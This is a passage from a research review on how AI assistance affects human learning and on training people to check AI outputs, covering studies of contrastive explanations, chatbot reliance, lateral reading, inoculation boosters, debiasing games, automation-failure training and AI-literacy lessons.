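One difference was that the ordinary feedback gave a definite verdict, while the AI offered a suggestion that people could accept or ignore. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may examine direct feedback more carefully than optional advice, or pay more attention to human experts than to an AI. If either explanation is right, committing to an answer first may teach people much only when they then get feedback they take seriously. A chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes can't easily provide such feedback, because users can't be sure its corrections are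 right.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

People with a wrong answer in mind may need to know why it is wrong, and they won't necessarily learn that from an argument for the right answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) therefore built a system that compares the AI's choice with the one the user would probably have made.

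Participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested Pilates for her.

To predict what users would choose, the researchers first asked laypeople online to pick exercises for other invented people. They used these choices to estimate how much weight laypeople give to an exercise's intensity, the person's goals, and preferences such as being indoors. For each new case, the system scored every exercise with these weights and took the highest-scoring one that the AI had not chosen. For Natalie, this was resistance training. The system predicted an average layperson's choice and didn't adapt to the individual user.

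It then compared the two exercises using weights estimated from an expert's choices:

difference on feature *i* = *w*ᵢ × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Here *w*ᵢ is the expert's weight for the feature, and fit measures how well the exercise suits the person on that feature. A positive difference favours the AI's choice. GPT-4 used these differences to explain briefly that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation instead gave all the reasons for choosing pilates.

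The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed results from 628 of the 800 they recruited. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during practice | Right answers alone afterwards | Wrong AI suggestions followed during practice |
|---|---|---|
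| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the user's own choice, after answering | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | – |

People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted one later scored eight points higher, or about 0.4 of a question out of five, than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The two groups had made about equally good decisions during practice. It is less clear whether the prediction itself mattered, because the advantage over contrasting the AI's choice with a random alternative was not significant (p = 0.09).

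The comparison with no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues dropped people who scored below 20% during practice, but only from the AI groups, which would have raised those groups' averages. Their published tests also suggest that only about 87 people remained in the no-AI group, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. Adjusting for the first five questions reduces this problem but may not remove it.

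Answering before seeing the AI's choice again brought no clear benefit. People who answered first saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with their own, rather than with a prediction of what they would choose. They did not learn significantly more than people given one-sided explanations, and they felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the comparison with the predicted choice before answering. In Trattner's study of health claims, evidence-first practice also showed no advantage over answer-first practice.

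Contrasting explanations taught people something about choosing exercises, but did not make them better at rejecting the AI's mistakes during practice. This may be partly because of how the researchers constructed the mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose and compared it with an even less suitable one, so people saw an explanation of why one wrong answer was better than another. The researchers did not test whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes once they had learned more about the task.

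### When the AI supplies the solution

Many people use a chatbot to get an answer rather than to study an explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants, chosen at random, had a chatbot based on GPT-5 while they worked on fraction or reading problems. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given the chatbot each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

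| Last three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 307 people | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first row is not reliable evidence of harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could solve three by copying its answers. This removed a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If a quarter of the AI group had also been removed, and the additional people removed had all scored zero on the last three problems, the AI group's average would have been about 74%, eliminating the gap.

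Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment, adding a test before anyone had AI. The exclusion rates were then similar, and the gap shrank to six points but was still significant (p = 0.020). The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment, where people also took a test beforehand, both differences were significant.

In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in solved problems, so some of the loss may have been in willingness to try rather than ability. But people earned nothing for right answers, and the AI had just disappeared without explanation, so some may have stopped caring about the task. All the tests came immediately after the AI was removed, so they didn't measure whether the effect would last until the next day.

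Riva, La Rocca and colleagues describe two more experiments in their review of AI's effects on human abilities, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave an AI assistant to some of 52 software developers, chosen at random, for a 35-minute task with an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, developers who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

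Developers in the AI group who asked about concepts or for explanations learned more than those who handed the work to the AI. But the researchers didn't assign developers to use the AI in these ways, and those who asked for explanations may already have known more or cared more about learning. The result therefore doesn't show that asking for explanations would protect everyone's learning.

The other experiment is the high-school mathematics trial mentioned earlier, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in practice but worse on the later exam. The trial also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. According to Riva and colleagues, this tutor largely prevented the loss on the exam. There's no sign in these results, though, that it left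 students better at mathematics than practice without AI.

### Does steering people towards hints help?

A hint-giving tutor keeps the key step with the student, but Bastani and colleagues' version also included material from teachers. The trial can't separate the benefit of withholding the answer from the benefit of better hints. Other experiments help a little. Contractor and Reyes found six, including this trial, in which researchers randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool:

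| How researchers steered learners | Difference in later test scores |
|---|---|
| Hint-giving mathematics tutor | +0.18 standard deviations |
| Written guidance, in one experiment | +0.22 |
| Written guidance, in another | No gain, although students pasted fewer questions |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A scaffolded tutor | Similar to ordinary ChatGPT |

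This is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose different prompts, because the researchers assigned the support. But each row compares the support with less guided use of AI, so a positive difference could mean that the support taught people something extra or that it prevented ordinary AI use from doing harm. Bastani and colleagues' trial is an example of the latter.

Comparing people by how they chose to use an AI is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. In Liu and colleagues' repeat of the fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This looks as if asking for hints prevents harm, but participants chose for themselves whether to ask for hints.

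But the people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. They had practised much as the control group had, yet scored 12 points higher, which suggests that they were more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of people who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, but so few easy problems can't rule out differences in ability or effort.

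*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance over a longer period, in a summer course at the University of Tehran. It divided 50 statistics students into three groups. One group practised without AI, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training. The training and weekly reminders encouraged students to ask for reasoning before answers, get hints one step at a time, test themselves and verify the chatbot's output. No group had any help during quizzes or the final exam.

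| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice assignment | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Last quiz, without help | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam two weeks later, without help | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

The pattern is what one would expect from a desirable difficulty. Students with guidance did no better than students without AI on the last practice assignment, but had the highest average on the quiz that followed. However, the evidence is weak:

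- The researchers balanced the groups by hand using first-week scores, so the assignment wasn't random.
- They analysed only 37 students, 12 or 13 in each group.
- They moved two students who had ignored the guidance into the unrestricted group, and two unrestricted students who had used the chatbot in the recommended way into the guided group. This could have put the more conscientious students together.
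- The difference on the last quiz was borderline (p = 0.045 on one test and 0.055 on another), and the differences on the practice assignment and the exam were not significant.

If the guidance did work, it would have produced a gain over practice without AI, not just prevented a loss. Amanlou and colleagues consider this a promising pattern to test in a larger randomised study.

The chat records show that students in the guided group sought reasoning over answers in 100% of their chats, compared with 22% in the unrestricted group. But the guided students critically evaluated the chatbot's output in only 41% of their chats, even though they had explicit instructions to verify it. The unrestricted group did so in 30%, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). These figures seem to describe the groups after the researchers had moved the four students, so part of any difference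 comes from that move. Guidance may change what people ask an AI for more easily than it changes whether they check its answers.

### Help that left people better off

Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, described earlier, students with access to AI later knew more about their topic. Riva and colleagues cite a gain of 0.27 standard deviations that persisted for a week. The current version of Contractor and Reyes's paper reports gains of 0.28 immediately and 0.21 a week later, though the second figure is uncertain.

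Some of the immediate gain may come from students breaking the test rules. More students in the AI group admitted doing so, and the gain falls to 0.15 when everyone who admitted it is excluded. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

One reason for the gain may be that AI took over work that the test didn't measure. Students with access to AI spent about five percentage points less of their time writing and about four points more reading and searching. The test covered gene editing or carbon capture, so understanding the topic was more useful than polishing sentences. If the students had needed to learn to write, the same help might have replaced useful practice.

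Contractor and Reyes randomised students' access to AI but only observed how they used it. Of those who used it, 61% mostly had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had AI do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later, writing without AI, they did slightly worse than the control group. This is an example of good performance without learning, but it probably rests on only six or seven students. Students who used AI for explanations were still ahead of the control group on the knowledge test a week later, although that difference was not significant either (p = 0.095).

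Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students had one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a class designed around active learning, in random order. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time, even though active learning is a good way to teach. But they took their tests immediately after each lesson, so the results can't show whether the gain lasted. The trial also doesn't identify which feature of the tutor helped, because a tutor differs from a class in many ways.

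Other studies in the review show that AI can improve people's work while building little or no lasting skill, without causing visible harm. In a randomised experiment with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved the essays of those who used it, but they did not differ significantly from students with other kinds of support in how much knowledge they gained or how well they could apply it. Customer-support workers, by contrast, kept some of their productivity gains during outages of their AI assistant. This suggests they had learned something from it, although the outages were not randomised.

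### Would these skills help people check an AI?

Subject knowledge helps people check AI outputs, as the extension-lead example showed. Someone who lets an AI do all her programming may end up unable to tell whether its code is sound. The losses in these experiments are therefore worrying, even though none of the experiments measured checking.

A gain in subject knowledge is weaker evidence of skill in evaluating AI outputs. People who learn to solve fraction problems can check an AI's answer by solving the problem again, but that takes as much work as doing it without the AI. Checking a long answer efficiently requires the separate skill of deciding which claims need testing. Programmers also have to notice what is missing. A programmer who can write a secure login page may still approve one that doesn't limit password attempts, because every line she reads is correct.

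Some of these experiments also gave people no practice at finding the AI's mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina's assistant was always right, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs the solutions to the fraction problems. As in the fact-checking studies, people could reasonably stop checking the AI, even if they learned a lot about food or fractions. Even a tutor that gives hints can lead people to stop checking if its hints are always reliable.

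Finally, people taking the tests were told which problem to solve, so the tests measured their ability to solve it and not their habit of checking an AI's answers unprompted. Practice in mathematics can improve that ability without changing how often people use it to check those answers.

A field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, which Riva and colleagues also summarise, comes closest to testing reviewing skill. Lawyers with access to an AI drafting assistant wrote better drafts with it, and junior lawyers improved the most. After three months, the researchers asked everyone to mark up a document unaided. Senior lawyers who had had access to the AI did better on this task than those who had not, but juniors showed no average gain. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from judging the AI's drafts, while the juniors mainly received text better than their own.

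An observational study in the same review raises the possibility that AI can instead weaken experts' skills. After doctors began routinely using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The patients or working conditions may have changed too, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall. If it did, the doctors had lost some of their skill at noticing growths, the part of the job that the AI had been doing for them.

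## Can checking be taught by lessons and practice?

Researchers have also tried to teach people to check information without using interface features, and some retested people weeks or months later. Their results suggest how long a habit of checking can last under good conditions, and a panel beside a chatbot is unlikely to do better than a well-taught course.

### Learning to leave the page

Someone can study an unfamiliar website closely and still be fooled. Professional fact-checkers leave the site before giving it much attention, open new tabs and find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who studied how fact-checkers work, call this lateral reading. An opinion article in Education Week (2023) gives the example of a group called ILSI, whose whole website a reader could go through without learning that the food company Mars had left the group because it didn't want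 to be involved in "advocacy-led studies". According to the article, students don't read laterally of their own accord, but they can learn to.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested whether lessons could teach checking in an urban American school district. After training, high-school teachers taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. Students may not need a teacher in the room to learn the skill, since *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students learned it in an online course they took in their own time.

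The lessons were spread out, so the improvement is unlikely to be just a reaction to something students heard the day before. But a test at the end of a course can't show whether they still read laterally a year later.

The method can give students reason to trust a site as well as to doubt it, because a search can reveal that an obscure site has a good reputation. Students' scores reflect this only if the test included enough credible sites.

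Lateral reading needs some adjustment for chatbots. Looking up a website's publisher often helps readers decide whether to trust the site, but the woman with the extension lead could not check the figure of 3,900 watts by looking up the company behind the chatbot. She would have to compare the figure with another source, such as the instructions that came with the lead.

### How quickly does inoculation fade?

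Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains the trick. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people in five experiments to find out how long the protection lasts. Some people received a booster, meaning a second dose of training, after eight or nine days. The table shows the advantage over a control group in standard deviations:

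| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six misleading techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The effect of the text roughly halved in eight days and then faded more slowly, much as memories do. The game's effect was just as strong at first, but by day nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. The video had a weaker effect that faded less. Maertens and colleagues contradict themselves about the video. They say in the abstract that video training can work for a month, but in the discussion they say its effect lost significance within two weeks. The 29-day result in the table comes from their last experiment, which had 2,220 participants.

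These three rows measure different things. The text experiment asked people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after they saw a misleading petition. Without the training, the average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. With it, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%, so the text seems to have both taught people the fact and protected them from the petition. That is useful, but the experiment measured something closer to recall than to checking.

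The game experiment mainly measured how reliable people found misleading posts, so lower ratings could reflect either better judgement or a general loss of trust. Only the video experiments compared people's ratings of manipulative posts with their ratings of neutral ones, which comes closer to measuring judgement. Trained people were better at telling the two apart, and still were a month later. But recognising manipulative language wouldn't help anyone spot a mistake in a calm, clearly written answer about an extension lead.

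The results for the video boosters are the most useful for designers. One booster repeated the original video, another only reminded people how to recognise manipulative language, and a third repeated only the warning about misinformation. After 29 days, people who had been reminded of the method had an advantage of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the repeated video, 0.26 for the warning and 0.23 for no booster. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the reminder and no booster is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The warning made no significant difference to how much people remembered or how motivated they felt.

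The evidence for boosters is weaker elsewhere. People who read the climate text twice remembered it much better after a month than people who read it once, but their advantage on the main measure was not significant (p = 0.085).

### Games that teach people about bias

The longest follow-ups come from training against biases in reasoning, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a single session with either an instructional video or a game that also gave people practice and personal feedback. They retested people at least two months later. City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* gives the average reduction in bias:

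| Training | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first three biases | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first three biases | 19% | 20% |
| Game, three other biases | 32% | 24% |
| Video, three other biases | 25% | 19% |

These effects lasted well for training that took a single session. They also extended to problems in contexts and formats that the training had not covered, which is a reasonable sign of transfer. The games worked better than the videos, possibly because they included practice and feedback, but games and videos also differ in other ways.

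In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, Morewedge and colleagues later tested whether the training carried over to a business decision. Students from three graduate business programmes played one of the games, in which an amateur detective looks for a missing neighbour. They also worked on a case about a racing team. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the story and the possible payoffs encourage people to enter the race, but a careful look at the data shows that the engine is almost certain to fail. Trained students were more likely to withdraw, which was the right decision.

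PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* treats this as an answer to the worry that trained people might overcorrect. The answer is weak because withdrawing was also the cautious choice, so a student who had simply become more nervous about risk would have got the case right. The article acknowledges that this was a single field experiment and that earlier kinds of debiasing training had transferred less well.

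### Meeting the machine's mistakes

Most of the earlier experiments on lasting skill used AI assistants that were nearly always right. Researchers who study automated control systems have instead deliberately exposed trainees to failures.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The students first learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

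In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The warned students seem to have learned more from that single failure during the test than from the warning.

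At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Having seen the aid miss faults didn't make them any less likely to do so. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Both experiments were small, but they suggest that people learn to distrust only the function that failed. A chatbot user who catches an invented source may start opening links but still not check calculations.

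This kind of training may only make people more suspicious rather than improve their judgement, but it does at least get them to look at evidence, which can confirm a diagnosis as easily as refute it. On earlier faults, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same benefit in a larger study of 88 students (*Misuse of automation*, 2010). The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, followed by either five or 20 correct ones. When it then gave another wrong diagnosis, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen the aid fail. Only 11 students in total followed the wrong diagnosis, so the difference is uncertain (p ≈ 0.05 on an exact test). Students who had seen a failure kept checking more thoroughly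 for the full two hours, even as their trust partly recovered, and they did not take significantly longer over each decision.

Five of the 11 had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. An interface that counts clicks on sources would record such people as careful checkers.

These tests came on the same day as the failures, so they don't measure lasting skill. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that the tendency to follow a faulty aid "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It is fair to say that some trained people will still follow the aid, but too strong to say that training has no effect.

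### Lessons about AI itself

A cheaper approach is to tell people how chatbots work and where they go wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then did eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages:

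| Text | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| AI literacy | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |

The students who read the literacy text rejected significantly more right advice. They also accepted less wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were less willing to accept advice overall, and there's no sign that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their lower d′ isn't good evidence of harm either, because the groups were so small.

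When students rejected a wrong recommendation, they had to solve the puzzle themselves, and they got it right only 22 times out of 69. Puppart and Aru do cite a short text that worked. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice.

A longer lesson with practice had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop attended by 76 pupils. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, discussed faulty answers, and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and asking again. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

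| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Of the training studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people can evaluate AI outputs. The pupils still had the AI, the problems were new to them, and nothing in the chat window reminded them of the lesson. Pupils from the workshop were more selective about prompts, with a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). However, their judgements of the chatbot's replies depended significantly more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests better discrimination.

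Clerc and colleagues did not collect the chatbot's replies, so they could not compare pupils' judgements with what it had written. They treated replies to incomplete prompts as likely to be poor. A pupil who had learned that vague prompts produce bad answers could have judged the reply by the prompt, without examining the reply. That shortcut is sensible, but it would not catch a wrong answer to a clear prompt.

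Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. Two days is also a short delay, and Clerc and colleagues say they have not shown durable learning.

Warnings may help with the narrower problem of AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their political views. A short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in views by 48%. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, which is some evidence that it didn't make people suspicious of everything. But a smaller change in views doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because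 people can resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones.

People's ratings of their own learning are a poor guide here too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Puppart and Aru's students said the literacy text had taught them how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its correct advice. Among the French pupils, such ratings were almost unrelated to their scores (r = 0.01).

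Some workplace training isn't meant to teach people to check AI outputs. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that taught employees of the retailer Gap to treat an AI as a "thought partner". The researchers graded the documents that employees produced the same day, so the grades can't show whether anyone caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### What could an interface borrow?

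The effects that lasted for a month or more all came from training that taught people to remember a specific fact, misleading technique or bias. The debiasing videos lacked the games' personal feedback and practice, but they still had most of their original effect two months later. Practice and feedback may therefore matter more for how much people learn than for how long they remember it. This is a loose comparison, because the studies measured different skills, but it suggests that an interface should explain its method. For example, a panel could tell the user to find the figure the conclusion depends on and test it outside the chat. She could then apply that rule without the panel, but she would learn no such rule from a panel that marked the weakest claim in an answer without explanation.

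Software is also well suited to repeating the rule, for example after a week. The video boosters suggest that the reminder should explain how to find a mistake, since that would be closer to the booster that worked. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the booster that repeated only the warning.

Varied practice is harder to arrange. People ask chatbots many kinds of questions, but they may go weeks without seeing an error they could learn from, and the automation experiments suggest that experience with one kind of error doesn't prepare them for another. A tool could add short exercises that mix correct answers with ones that have different faults, such as a wrong figure, an invented source or a missing condition.

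Feedback is the main difficulty, because users can't rely on a chatbot's corrections. In an exercise, though, the designers know the answer in advance. A week after asking about the extension lead, the woman might see an answer about charging an electric bicycle that contains a planted error, choose which figure she would check, and then learn whether that figure was wrong. The exercise would have to be clearly separate from her real questions, because an error planted in advice about a heater could start a fire.

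An interface can't easily get people to attend training, because chatbot users can close any exercise they are shown. The American students, by contrast, were in a compulsory course, and the engineering students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment were paid for three days of training and testing.
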